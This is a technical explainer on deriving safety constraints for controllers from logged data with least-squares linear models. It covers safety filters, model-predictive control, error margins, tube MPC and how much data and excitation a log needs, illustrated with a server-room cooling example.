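# Safety constraints learned from logged data with linear dynamics models, and how accurate they must be

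## How a log becomes a constraint on a controller

A controller is a program or device that measures a system at regular intervals and sets something in response. Thermostats and cruise controls are controllers, and so is the software that runs the fans in a server hall. Many controllers must also keep some measured number within a limit. One way is to predict, before each action, what the number will be a moment later, and to rule out every action that would take it past the limit. The prediction needs a model of the system. Engineers can sometimes derive one from physics, but Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, count deriving and verifying accurate models among the most time-consuming tasks in designing a safety-critical controller. If the system has been running for a while, it takes less work to build the model from records of what the sensors measured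 and what the controller did. The simplest such model is a linear one, fitted by least squares.

One example is the cooling of a data centre, a building that houses many servers. The servers heat the air. Air handling units, each with a fan and a supply of cold water, cool the air and blow it into the aisles between the racks, where the temperature must stay below an upper bound. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google controller that used a linear model of this process. The actions are the settings the controller can change, here the fan speed and valve opening of each unit. The state consists of the current sensor readings, here air temperatures and pressure differences. Disturbances are factors that affect the system but that the controller cannot set, such as the power the servers draw or the temperature of the incoming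 water. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses the term more broadly, counting the model's own error as a disturbance along with wind and motor wear.

The safety quantity is the measured number that must stay within a limit, here the cold-aisle temperature. On a robot it might be a joint angle or a torque, and on a car the distance to the nearest obstacle. The log holds sequences of states, actions and next states. The logging controller is whatever chose the actions during the recording, which may have been a person, an older program or a random number generator. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that such plants are usually run by people or elaborate software, following a logic that nobody can write down as a formula. A model of single transitions avoids this difficulty because it can be fitted to the recorded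 states, actions and next states without knowing why each action was chosen.

### Fitting the model

The linear model has the form

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where x is a list of n state measurements, u a list of m actions and x′ the state one time step later. The matrix A describes how the state develops by itself. B holds the action coefficients, each of which tells how much one state variable changes per unit of one action. The term w collects the disturbances that nobody measured, together with everything that a linear formula misses.

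Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out the standard way of finding A and B. Take N logged transitions. Write the states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, the actions as the columns of U, and the next states as the columns of X′. Put X on top of U to form a taller matrix M with n + m rows, and put A and B next to each other to form Θ = [A B]. Without disturbances, X′ would equal ΘM exactly. With them, no Θ fits perfectly, and least squares picks the one that minimises ‖X′ − ΘM‖², the sum of all the squared one-step errors. Setting the derivative with respect to Θ to zero gives

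(X′ − ΘM)Mᵀ = 0

so that the errors left over have no linear relation to any logged state or action. Rearranging gives ΘMMᵀ = X′Mᵀ, and if MMᵀ has an inverse, the solution is

Θ = X′Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix to invert has n + m rows and columns regardless of the log's length, and the total amount of computation grows in proportion to N. Adding a row of ones to M gives the model a constant term, and adding a separate row for a measured disturbance includes it in the model.

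The inverse exists exactly when M has rank n + m, which means that no row of M is a weighted sum of the other rows. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for noise-free data, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the log to determine A and B uniquely. The log must contain at least n + m transitions, which need not be consecutive and may come from separate runs. A log does not meet the condition if, for example, the old controller always set the fan speed in fixed proportion to one temperature. The fan's row is then a multiple of the temperature's row, and no calculation can separate the two effects. Engineers use the word excitation for the independent variation that prevents this.

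In a small example from van Waarde and colleagues, the system has two states and one action, so the rank condition requires three transitions, but the log contains only two. In the true system, a unit of action raises the first state by 1. The formula for all the models that reproduce the log exactly contains a free parameter, and depending on its value, a unit of action raises the first state by 1, leaves it unchanged or lowers it by 1. Someone trying to keep that state below a limit could not tell from this log which way to push. The two transitions are still enough to compute a feedback rule that stabilises every one of those models, which illustrates the paper's main point that different tasks require different amounts of information. This result is of little help in constraining another controller's actions, because a constraint requires a prediction for any action that controller proposes,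 including actions unlike any in the log.

The same fit is also called dynamic mode decomposition with control, after a method for systems with very many measurements. *Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (2014) stresses that the method takes arbitrary input histories, whereas an older technique relied on the response to short test impulses. In *Efficient data-driven regression for reduced-order modeling of spatial pattern formation* (2025), the problem is underdetermined, meaning that many matrices fit the data equally well, and it is solved with a singular value decomposition, a factorisation that sorts the patterns in the data by strength. This usually gives the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among all those that fit, which is a sensible default for compressing data but risky for a safety limit. On van Waarde's two transitions, it gives an action coefficient of about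 −0.11 for the first state, where the true value is 1. The one-step error on the log is still zero, so the fit does not reveal the mistake.

### Variants of the fit

The squared error is a sum over the rows of Θ, so a designer can fit each row separately. Someone who cares about only one temperature can fit just the row that predicts it and get the same coefficients as in the full fit. That row alone can predict only one step ahead, because a two-step prediction also needs the other states' next-step values.

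Dalal and colleagues take the shortcut in a somewhat different form. They predict only the safety quantity c, by the formula

c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u

in which a neural network g takes the current state and puts out the action coefficients. This is a control-affine model: linear in the action, while its dependence on the state can be as curved as the network allows. It has no term for drift. With u at zero the formula predicts no change at all, so a room that warms up by itself would need an extra term.

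A single set of readings often leaves out something that matters. Temperatures along the server racks take a while to respond to a valve, and one reading does not show how much cooling is already on its way. An autoregressive model with inputs deals with this by adding past values to the list of predictors. Lazic and colleagues used

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + Cd[t−1]

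where d stands for the measured disturbances and each step lasts 30 seconds, so that the model draws on two and a half minutes of history. They settled on five steps by cross-validation, which means fitting on one part of the data and comparing the candidates on another. Nothing changes in the algebra except that M has more rows. The price is a larger number of unknowns: with one temperature, one valve and one disturbance there are 11 coefficients instead of 3, and the log has to contain enough variation to separate all of them. Lazic and colleagues kept the count down by using the floor plan. They predicted each cold-aisle temperature only from temperatures and fan speeds in the three closest aisles or at the six closest air handling units, and places with the same layout shared their coefficients.

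A designer who has a rough physical model can still use it. Schoellig and colleagues describe subtracting the physical model's prediction from each recorded next state and fitting the linear model to the remainder. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' predictions. Sometimes the physics determines the effect of the action, so B is known and only A must be found. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) works out this case, in which the rank condition applies only to the logged states, not to the actions. This can help when a plant's old controller hardly ever varied its settings, but the assumed B must be right, because the log cannot correct it.

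### From prediction to inequality

Write y for the safety quantity and L for its limit. At the moment of decision the current state, the past values and the measured disturbances are all known numbers, so the fitted row reduces to

predicted y′ = p + b·u

where p gathers everything already known and b holds the action coefficients. Requiring the prediction to respect the limit gives p + b·u ≤ L, or

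b·u ≤ L − p.

This is the learned constraint. With one action, it sets a minimum or maximum for that action, depending on the sign of b. With several actions, it allows every combination on one side of a flat boundary, and each further limit adds another boundary. Designers normally lower L by a margin so that a small prediction error does not cause a violation.

Correcting an unsafe action takes little computation because the model is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues first tried a neural network that took both the state and the action as inputs. This approach turned unsafe actions into safe ones, but it required gradient descent at every decision. The step size had to be chosen carefully because the components of the action differed so much in sensitivity, and the search could end in a solution that was only locally optimal.

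An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let y be the temperature of a server room in degrees above its setpoint, and let u be the cooling, from 0 for off to 1 for full power. Suppose that a fit to the room's log has produced

y′ = 0.9y + 0.6 − 0.5u

and that y must not exceed 2. According to the fit, a tenth of the excess temperature leaks away at each step, the servers add 0.6 degrees and full cooling removes 0.5. The room is now at y = 1.8. The prediction is therefore 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.5u, which is 2.22 − 0.5u, and keeping it at or below 2 means that u must be at least 0.44. Had the fit returned +0.5 for the action coefficient, the same algebra would have demanded u ≤ −0.44, and the cooling unit has no such setting.

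### Safety filters and model-predictive control

A safety filter sits between an existing controller and the system. At each step it takes the proposed action and looks for the closest action that satisfies the constraint:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to b·u ≤ L − p and the limits on u itself.

If an energy-saving program proposes u = 0.2 for the server room, the filter raises it to 0.44, but it leaves a proposal of 0.7 unchanged. The filter works the same way whether the proposal comes from a hand-tuned controller, a human operator or a reinforcement learning agent, which is a program that improves by trial and error. Dalal and colleagues had reinforcement learning agents in mind. An agent that learns about a limit only through penalties has to break it many times before the penalties take effect, and on a physical plant that is unacceptable from the first day. With a linear constraint,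 the filter solves a small standard optimisation problem, which has a closed-form solution if no more than one limit binds at a time.

Model-predictive control, or MPC, uses the model to choose the actions. The controller plans several steps ahead, picks the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost that keeps every predicted state within its limits, applies the first action, and then plans again from the new measurement. In the server room, suppose the controller plans two steps ahead and the cost is the sum of the squared cooling levels. A controller that uses the least cooling that meets the limit at each step sets u to 0.44, reaches the limit, and then needs 0.8 to stay there. The two-step plan sets u to about 0.59 and then 0.66, which has a lower total cost and brings the room to 1.92 and then to 2. The second prediction starts from the first, so any error in the model carries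 forward along the plan, but replanning from a new measurement at every step limits the effect.

MPC can also use the learned model's predictions in its cost instead of in hard limits. Lazic and colleagues replanned every 30 seconds, assuming that disturbances would stay constant over the plan, and penalized the squared distances of temperature and pressure from their targets. Hard limits applied only to the range of the fans and valves and to how far they could move in one step. The controller therefore used the learned model to steer the temperature towards a target set by the operators, but no predicted temperature was strictly forbidden. Schoellig and colleagues describe a compromise for cases where a hard limit might leave the controller with no permitted action. The controller may exceed the limit, but incurs a penalty for doing so. In convex problems (a class that includes linear models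 with linear limits and a quadratic cost), a large enough penalty ensures that the plan exceeds the limit only when no plan can satisfy it.

### Limits that must hold later as well

Meeting the limit at the next step does not ensure that the controller can meet it afterwards. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem underlying safety-critical control. In the server room with full cooling available, a setting of 0.8 holds the temperature steady even at y = 2. Suppose a worn fan caps the cooling at 0.7. At y = 1.8 the one-step constraint requires only 0.44, which the unit can deliver. But even if the unit runs at 0.7 from then on, the temperature rises to 1.87, 1.93, 1.99 and then 2.04, so the violation was already unavoidable at 1.8. The designer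 needs a control-invariant set, which is a set of states in which some available action always keeps the next state inside the set. If such a set lies entirely within the limits, a controller that starts in it can stay safe indefinitely. With full cooling, all temperatures up to 2 form such a set. With the worn fan, no such set exists within the limit, because the room settles at 2.5 even under the strongest cooling available.

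The computation needed to find the largest invariant set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so designers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set, together with a rule that limits how fast h may fall. The rule requires h(x′) to be at least (1 − γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1. For the server room, h can be 2 − y, the distance left to the limit. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain one-step constraint. With γ at 0.5, the room may use up no more than half of the remaining distance in one step, so from 1.8 it may go no higher than 1.9, and the cooling must be at least 0.64. The rule protects the system only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies it, and Schoellig and colleagues note that such a function is generally hard to construct when the dynamics are nonlinear.

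A predictive safety filter instead plans ahead, as MPC does. It accepts a proposed action only if, according to the model, some sequence of further actions respects all the limits and ends in a small set already known to be invariant. Otherwise it changes the action as little as possible. The designer has to find only that small final set in advance, but the filter must solve a planning problem at every step. The backup plan, like the barrier function and the invariant set, is computed from the model, so any errors in a fitted model carry over into the plan.

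Dalal and colleagues use none of these methods. They concede that an action can in general have consequences long after it is taken, but argue that in cooling systems, robot arms and vehicles, an adjustment over one or a few steps is enough if the limit has reasonable slack. That holds for the server room as long as full cooling is available. With the worn fan, no amount of slack would help, because the room ends up above 2 from any starting temperature.

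## What proofs say about the error a constraint can tolerate

The calculations so far treated the fitted coefficients as the true ones. A fit to noisy data almost never recovers the true values exactly, so the controller may permit an action that breaks the limit. The proofs in this section assume a bound on the errors and derive how far the designer must lower the limit. Their guarantee depends on that bound being correct. The designer must get the bound separately, from the data used for the fit or from tests on held-out trajectories.

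### From coefficient errors to a margin

Let A and B be the true matrices and Â and B̂ the fitted ones. Subtracting the prediction from the true next state gives

x′ − (Âx + B̂u) = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + w.

An error in A adds prediction error in proportion to the size of the state, and an error in B adds it in proportion to the size of the action. The disturbance w adds error regardless of either. The same fitted model can therefore predict well when the actions are small and badly when they are large, even if the system is perfectly linear.

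Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual next step, which is to treat the whole right-hand side as a single disturbance, w̃. If the states, the actions and w all have bounds, then w̃ has one too. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use the bound

|w̃| ≤ σ + ε_A·r_x + ε_B·r_u

for every entry of w̃. Here σ is the largest value that any entry of w can take, and r_x and r_u are the largest absolute values that the limits allow for a state variable and an action. To get ε_A, add up the absolute errors in each row of Â and take the largest sum. ε_B is the same for B̂.

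The margin is the most that w̃ can push the safety quantity towards its limit L, so if the prediction is no higher than L minus the margin, the true value is no higher than L. The bound on w̃ assumes that the state is within its limits, so the proof uses induction. The state starts within its limits, so the bound holds for the first step, and a permitted action keeps the next state within its limits too. The same reasoning applies to every later step, provided that a permitted action exists at each one.

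Suppose that in the server room the true behaviour is now y′ = 0.9y + 0.6 − 0.5u, and the fit is correct except for the action coefficient, which came out as −0.6. At y = 1.8 the filter requires 2.22 − 0.6u ≤ 2, so it accepts any u of at least 0.367. At u = 0.367 the true temperature rises to 2.037, which violates the limit of 2. A designer who knows that the coefficient may be off by 0.1 has to assume a cooling effect of only 0.5. The constraint then becomes 2.22 − 0.5u ≤ 2, which gives the correct minimum, u = 0.44. An error in the other direction only wastes energy. With a fitted coefficient of −0.4, the filter requires u to be at least 0.55, and at u = 0.55 the true temperature is 1.945.

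A filter is particularly vulnerable to optimistic errors. If the proposal is too weak, the filter corrects it only until the prediction exactly meets the limit, so the entire error becomes a violation. Planners have the same weakness. In *SAD-Flower*, a paper on planning trajectories, Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026) call it model exploitation. An optimiser finds a plan that does well under the learned model but fails in reality because of the model's errors.

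The margin in this example is 0.1u, so it grows with the action. A simpler design subtracts the largest margin over all actions, 0.1, from the limit. The constraint is then 2.22 − 0.6u ≤ 1.9, and the smallest action the filter allows is 0.533, although 0.44 would be enough. The bound by Dean and colleagues is similar to this simpler design, because it uses the largest state and action that the limits allow rather than the current ones.

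### How much error the strongest action can absorb

Suppose the prediction can be off by up to w in addition to the error in the action coefficient. The constraint is then 2.22 − 0.5u + w ≤ 2. Full cooling satisfies it only if w is at most 0.28. If w can be larger, no setting of the unit is certain to keep the room within its limit. The same bound follows from the fitted model, which predicts 1.62 at full cooling, 0.38 below the limit. The coefficient error uses up 0.1 of that margin and leaves 0.28.

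The general rule is that the total error has to fit within the room that the strongest available action leaves:

ε_a·|y| + ε_b·|u| + w ≤ L − (prediction under the strongest action)

where ε_a and ε_b bound the errors in the coefficients of y and u. This makes the tolerable error a property of the plant as well as of the model. A cooling unit with twice the capacity would leave more room and could run safely on a worse fit.

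The room for error also depends on the state. An error of 0.28 is tolerable at y = 1.8 for one step, but if it persists, the temperature is 2 after that step and 2.18 after the next, even under full cooling. To stay safe indefinitely, the controller must be able to keep the temperature from rising above 2 when y = 2. The fit predicts 1.8 there under full cooling, which leaves room for a total error of 0.2. For example, if the coefficient of 0.9 is accurate to within 0.02, it contributes up to 0.04. If the action coefficient contributes up to 0.1, everything else, including the servers' changing heat output, may add no more than 0.06. With no other errors, an action coefficient of −0.6 could be off by as much as 0.2, or a third of its value.

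Coefficient errors can also mislead the designer about which limits the plant can hold. When the worn fan caps the cooling at 0.7, the true room settles at 2.5, but the fit with −0.6 predicts that it settles at 1.8. The designer would wrongly conclude that all temperatures up to 2 form an invariant set. Applying the rule reveals the mistake. At y = 2 the fit predicts 1.98 under the strongest available cooling, which leaves a margin of 0.02, while the coefficient error alone can reach 0.07.

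### When the sign is wrong

If the action coefficient has the wrong sign, the filter can cause a violation that would not have happened without it. Suppose a room is at y = 1.5 and the controller proposes u = 0.9, which holds the temperature at 1.5 for as long as it continues. If the fitted coefficient is +0.5 instead of −0.5, the filter requires 1.95 + 0.5u ≤ 2 and cuts the cooling to 0.1, so the room warms to 1.9. At the next step the fitted model predicts 2.31 even with no cooling, so no setting satisfies the constraint. A filter that then minimizes the predicted violation switches the cooling off, and the temperature rises to 2.31, above the limit of 2.

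A margin protects against this only if the error bound is smaller than the coefficient's magnitude. If the fit returns −0.3 with a possible error of 0.4, the true coefficient may lie between −0.7 and +0.1. More cooling then raises the worst-case prediction, so the cautious choice is to leave the unit off. But a room without cooling warms up towards 6, and no margin can prevent that. A least-squares fit does not by itself indicate this problem, as the two-transition log in the previous section showed.

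### How errors grow over several steps

A controller that looks only one step ahead starts each prediction from a fresh measurement, so its errors do not build up. Without a margin, the safety quantity can exceed the limit by at most the one-step error e, as long as the required actions are available. A control barrier function without a margin permits a larger excess. With γ = 0.5, the rule lets the predicted distance to the limit shrink by half at each step, and the error can reduce it by up to another e. A room that starts at the limit can therefore exceed it by e, then by 1.5e, and eventually by almost 2e.

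In a plan of several steps, the errors carry forward. Let e_k be the gap between the true and the predicted value after k steps. In a system with one state, the model multiplies the existing gap by its coefficient a, and a new one-step error of at most e comes on top:

|e_k| ≤ e + a·e + a²·e + … + aᵏ⁻¹·e = e(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a).

The formula holds for positive a other than 1. If a is 1, the sum is k·e. The table gives the factor by which the one-step error has grown.

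| Coefficient a | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | none |

After five steps, the accumulated error is similar for a = 0.9 and a = 1.1. After twenty steps, an error of 0.01 per step grows to 0.09 in the stable system (a = 0.9) and 0.57 in the unstable one (a = 1.1). With several state variables, powers of the matrix Â replace powers of a, and the sum stays bounded if those powers shrink to zero. Schoellig and colleagues point to recent work on when a model that predicts several steps at once can reduce this compounding.

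### Constraint tightening and tubes

In MPC, the margin has to cover the accumulated error, so it grows along the plan. This is called constraint tightening. In the server room, with the correct action coefficient of −0.5 and a total one-step error of up to 0.1, the planned temperature may be at most 1.9 after one step, 1.81 after two and 1.73 after three. Later in a long plan, the limit approaches 1, and the room can only stay that cool under full cooling.

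Such a plan is far too pessimistic, because the controller will measure the temperature again before most of those steps and can respond. Tube MPC takes this response into account from the start. Its action is a planned part plus a correction proportional to the gap between the measured and planned temperatures. If each degree above the plan adds 1 to the cooling setting, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.9, so the gap never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. The true temperature stays within that distance of the plan, in a band called the tube. The planned temperature can therefore go up to 1.83.

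The corrections use some of the cooling, up to 0.17 in either direction, so the plan has to keep its own settings between 0.17 and 0.83. Holding the room at 1.83 takes a setting of exactly 0.83. With an error of 0.11 per step, neither the open-loop plan nor the tube can keep the limit indefinitely. Feedback lets the plan use less cooling, but it does not raise the tolerable error in this example, because the tolerable error depends on the strength of the cooling unit. But in an unstable system, a long plan needs feedback. With a = 1.1, the same correction reduces the factor to 0.6 and the accumulated error to at most 2.5 times the one-step error.

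*Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the best way to respond to disturbances is NP-hard even when the model is exact, meaning that no efficient method is known. Designers therefore use tubes as a compromise, restricting themselves to simple feedback rules like the one above and tightening the limits so that every trajectory inside the tube is safe.

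### A guarantee for a system with estimated dynamics

Dean and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for the constrained linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in which a controller minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost while keeping the states and actions within linear limits. They assume that the true system is linear, that the controller measures the full state, and that no entry of the disturbance exceeds σ. They also assume that, before collecting any data under the new controller, the designer has a rough estimate of A and B with known error bounds. They remark that no guarantee of safety would be possible without such prior knowledge.

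Their method avoids choosing the feedback rule directly. If the rule is u = Kx, the effect of an old disturbance on the present state involves powers of A + BK, which makes the search for a K that respects the limits non-convex, and such problems are generally hard to solve. System level synthesis, which Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *System Level Synthesis*, survey, lets the designer choose the behaviour of the whole closed loop instead. The unknowns are the responses Φ_x(t) and Φ_u(t), which describe what a disturbance does to the state and to the action t steps later. They have to follow the fitted model,

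Φ_x(t+1) = ÂΦ_x(t) + B̂Φ_u(t), with Φ_x(1) equal to the identity matrix.

This condition is linear in the unknowns, and the limits stay convex. Under the fitted model, a single state that starts at zero never exceeds σ times the sum of all |Φ_x(t)|. Once the designer has found suitable responses, a formula gives the controller that produces them.

Model errors set off a chain reaction. A disturbance moves the state and the action, and the errors in the coefficients turn these movements into a further disturbance. Its size is at most τ times that of the original one, where, for one state and one action,

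τ = ε_A·Σ|Φ_x(t)| + ε_B·Σ|Φ_u(t)|.

The further disturbance causes another, at most τ² times the original, and so on. If τ is below 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − τ) times the original disturbance. The designer tightens the limits to allow for this increase, treating the starting state as one more disturbance. According to the theorem, any controller computed from a solution of the tightened problem stabilises the true system and keeps it within its limits at every future step. The proof does not require the designer to compute an invariant set.

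The proof printed in 2019 wrongly replaces the sum in the formula for τ with the larger of its two terms. Suppose the fit is x′ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 1, and the controller sets u = −x. According to the fit, the state never exceeds 1. If each coefficient is off by 0.1, the true system may be x′ = 1.1x + 0.9u + w. Under this controller it becomes x′ = 0.2x + w, and the state can come arbitrarily close to 1.25. The printed inequality gives a bound of only 1.11. With the sum, τ is 0.2 and the bound is exactly 1.25. Restoring the sum doesn't change the theorem's form, but it makes the tightened problem harder to solve.

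Dean and colleagues compare this margin with the simpler one, σ + ε_A·r_x + ε_B·r_u, for which they prove a similar guarantee. Oddly, the simpler margin grows when the limits are relaxed, because it covers every state the limits allow. The margin based on the responses does not depend on the limits in this way, but it grows with the starting state's distance from zero. Since neither is always better, they suggest a designer could compute both and use the smaller.

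Their numerical example is a simulated object with a position and a velocity:

position′ = position + 0.1·velocity + disturbance
velocity′ = velocity + action + disturbance

Position and velocity must stay between −8 and 8 and the action between −4 and 4, and the disturbances are at most 0.1. The initial estimate is a random perturbation of the true matrices with ε_A = ε_B = 0.1. By the simpler formula, w̃ can be as large as 0.1 + 0.1·8 + 0.1·4 = 1.3, thirteen times the largest actual disturbance. If the fitted matrices equalled the true ones, even the highest permitted velocity would move the position by only 0.8 per step, so no controller could hold the position against a disturbance of 1.3.

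The response-based margin did yield controllers at this error level. They kept the system within its limits from several starting states while adding random variation of up to 0.5 to the action to make the log informative enough to improve the estimate. With an error of 0.001 and no added variation, the controllers could run closer to the limits and start from larger states. All of the theorem's assumptions hold by construction in these runs, so the runs illustrate the theorem but don't test its assumptions.

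An error of 0.1 is as large as the coefficient that links velocity to position. If the estimate had been exactly right, an error bound of that size would still have allowed for a system without the link, where the position drifts and the controller cannot correct it, so no method could have guaranteed the limits. The perturbed estimate presumably ruled such systems out, for example by putting the link at 0.15. This is the sign problem again, in a coefficient of A. A single error bound for the whole matrix can be small compared with entries of 1 and still be as large as the one small entry on which control depends.

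### What wide margins cost

A designer who is unsure of the error can assume a large one, but this reduces performance and, if the assumed error is large enough, leaves the controller with no permitted action. In the server room, holding the temperature at the limit takes a cooling level of 0.8, and each tenth of a degree of margin adds only 0.02. But suppose the designer assumes a total error of 0.3 when the real one never exceeds 0.05. At y = 1.8, a model with the correct coefficients predicts 1.72 under full cooling. Adding 0.3 gives 2.02, which is over the limit, so the controller finds no permitted setting, although a cooling level of 0.54 would have been enough to stay within it.

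Dean and colleagues also bound how much worse their controller performs than the best one for the true system. Part of the bound grows in proportion to the errors in A and B. The rest comes from the tightened limits, and it vanishes for small errors if the best controller stays clear of the limits. If the best controller runs right at a limit, any error worsens performance. This is normally the case for an energy-saving program that lets a room get as warm as allowed.

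Dean and colleagues calculate that second part using a comparison problem with the true matrices and limits tightened for roughly twice the error. In the example with position and velocity, the comparison problem has no solution for errors of 0.05 or more, while for errors up to 0.03 the tightening has almost no effect. This cut-off is consistent with the formula for τ. A unit of velocity moves the position by 0.1, so undoing a unit of disturbance in the position takes velocities that add up to at least ten, and twice the error times ten is below 1 only if the error is below 0.05. The cut-off applies to the bound on cost, so they could still construct controllers at an error of 0.1.

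More detailed knowledge of the error permits narrower margins. Bujarbaruah and colleagues describe the possible errors by a list of extreme matrices, and the true error may be any mixture of them. For a single step, the worst case lies at one of the extremes, so the controller only has to check each of them, as in the server-room calculation, which used −0.5. For longer plans, their margins are proportional to the size of the planned states and actions. They prove that if the tightened problem has a solution at the start, the system stays within its limits from then on. If the problem has no solution at some later step, the controller continues with the last plan that solved it.

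In a simulation with the same limits and disturbances as in Dean's example, Bujarbaruah and colleagues compared the sets of starting states from which each method could guarantee safety. Their set was about 12 times as large as that of Dean's method, partly because they took the diagonal entries of A as exactly known, whereas Dean's error bound allows for errors in every entry. Their set was only about 4 per cent larger than that of an established tube MPC method, but their method was much faster, taking 0.011 seconds to compute a three-step plan compared with 0.206 seconds for tube MPC.

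A follow-up paper, *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021), keeps the exact calculation for one-step plans and lumps all model error into a single disturbance for longer ones. In simulation, the controller ran up to 15 times faster than a tube MPC and still covered about 98 per cent of the tube MPC's set of starting states. Lumping therefore need not shrink this set much, provided that the designer can bound the individual entries of the matrices and not just their overall error.

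## What proofs say about how much data is needed, and of what kind

The margins so far were calculated from a bound on the errors in the fitted coefficients. A longer log makes that bound smaller, but how quickly depends on how the logging controller chose its actions.

### How much the actions must vary

Suppose the server room follows y′ = 0.9y + 0.6 − 0.5u + w, where w is now a random disturbance with standard deviation σ, independent from one step to the next. Suppose also that the logging controller picked u at random, without regard to the temperature. In a long log, the fitted action coefficient then differs from the true one by about

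Σ(u_t − ū)w_t / Σ(u_t − ū)²

where ū is the average action. Call the standard deviation of the actions their spread, s. The numerator adds up N random terms of typical size σs, some positive and some negative, so it grows only like σs√N. The denominator is Ns². Dividing one by the other gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake:

standard error = σ / (s√N).

With σ = 0.1 and 400 transitions, a spread of 0.05 gives a standard error of 0.1, and a spread of 0.5 gives 0.01. The narrow log would need 40,000 transitions to match the wide one. At 30 seconds per step, that is almost 14 days of data instead of three hours and twenty minutes. Lazic and colleagues tested a similar contrast on a real plant, comparing a week of ordinary logs with three hours of exploration.

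A designer who wants to be about 95 per cent sure of the coefficient uses two standard errors as the error bound, which is 0.2 for the narrow log of 400 transitions. With a fitted coefficient of −0.6, 0.2 was the largest error the room could tolerate, and it left no margin for the disturbances.

The coefficient of y, a, is easier to estimate because the temperature varies even if nobody touches the controls. Disturbances alone give the temperature a spread of σ/√(1 − a²). Substituting this into the formula gives a standard error of at most √((1 − a²)/N) in a long log, or about 0.022 for a = 0.9 and 400 transitions. The size of the disturbances, σ, cancels out because larger disturbances add noise to the estimate of a but also increase the temperature variation used to estimate it. They add only noise to the estimate of the action coefficient.

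### When the actions follow the state

Most logging controllers respond to the temperature, since that is their job. In the extreme case where u = −ky at every step, the rank condition fails. For any number c,

(a + ck)y + (b + c)u = ay + bu,

because the added terms, cky and cu, cancel. The models (a, b) and (a + ck, b + c) therefore have the same one-step errors throughout the log. Disturbances do not break the tie, because the controller responds to their effects by the same rule, and a longer log does not break it either.

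The models can still imply very different constraints. Suppose the old controller always set the cooling to half the temperature, u = 0.5y. The four models below fit its log equally well, and the first is the true one. The last column gives the cooling each model requires at y = 1.8 to keep the next temperature at or below 2.

| c | Model | Prediction at y = 1.8 | Cooling required |
|---|---|---|---|
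| 0 | 0.9y + 0.6 − 0.5u | 2.22 − 0.5u | at least 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 1.15y + 0.6 − u | 2.67 − u | at least 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.65y + 0.6 | 1.77 | none |
| 1 | 0.4y + 0.6 + 0.5u | 1.32 + 0.5u | none |

A filter using either of the last two models would let an energy-saving program switch the cooling off, and the room would warm to 2.22.

Each model's prediction differs from the true model's by c(u − 0.5y), which is zero for the action the old controller would have taken and grows as the proposed action moves away from it. A constraint fitted to such a log is therefore accurate for proposed actions that match the old controller's, which need checking least.

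Real controllers seldom follow an exact rule. If the action is 0.5y + η, where η is random variation unrelated to the temperature, the formula for the standard error still applies, but s is now the spread of η alone. A log whose actions vary widely can therefore contain little information. If the actions have a spread of 0.5 but the temperature accounts for 99 per cent of their variance, the spread of η is only 0.05, and the designer again needs 40,000 transitions.

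Variation that isn't random also works. Suppose the operators change the rule from u = 0.5y to u = 0.3y halfway through. Ignoring the constant term, each step multiplies the temperature by 0.65 under the first rule and by 0.75 under the second. The factor changed by 0.1 when the gain changed by 0.2, so each unit of cooling must remove 0.5 degrees. A cooler that sometimes runs at full power helps in a similar way, because it then can't follow its usual rule.

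All this assumes that the actions are unrelated to the disturbances that follow them. An operator might see a forecast of the servers' workload that is not in the log, and add just enough cooling to offset the coming heat. Cooling and heat then rise together and the temperature hardly changes, so the fitted coefficient for cooling tends to zero. A longer log only makes the designer more confident of this wrong answer. Adding the forecast to the log leads back to the earlier problem, because the action now follows a recorded quantity exactly. The effects of cooling and workload can be separated only if the cooling also varies independently of the forecast.

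### A bound for one continuous log

With several states and actions, the quantity that matters is the variation in whichever weighted combination of them varies least. The columns of the matrix M hold the state and action at each transition, and MMᵀ/N is the data covariance matrix (taken about zero rather than about the averages). Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the mean square of the combination that varies least, among those whose squared weights add up to 1. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. In the log with u = 0.5y + η, the combination u − 0.5y equals η and its squared weights add up to 1.25, so λ_min is at most the variance of η divided by 1.25.

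Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, use λ_min to bound all the coefficient errors at once. With a chosen probability, the square root of the sum of their squares stays below

σ√(nq / (Nλ_min))

where n is the number of state variables and q is a number from statistical tables that depends on the confidence level and on how many coefficients each row has. This replaces a more exact region, an ellipsoid that is narrow in the directions where the log varies a lot, with a ball as wide as the ellipsoid's longest axis. The designer gets a single number, but every coefficient is then treated as if it were the worst-determined one. Lu and colleagues derive the bound from the normal distribution that the estimates approach as the log grows, so it is an approximation for any actual log.

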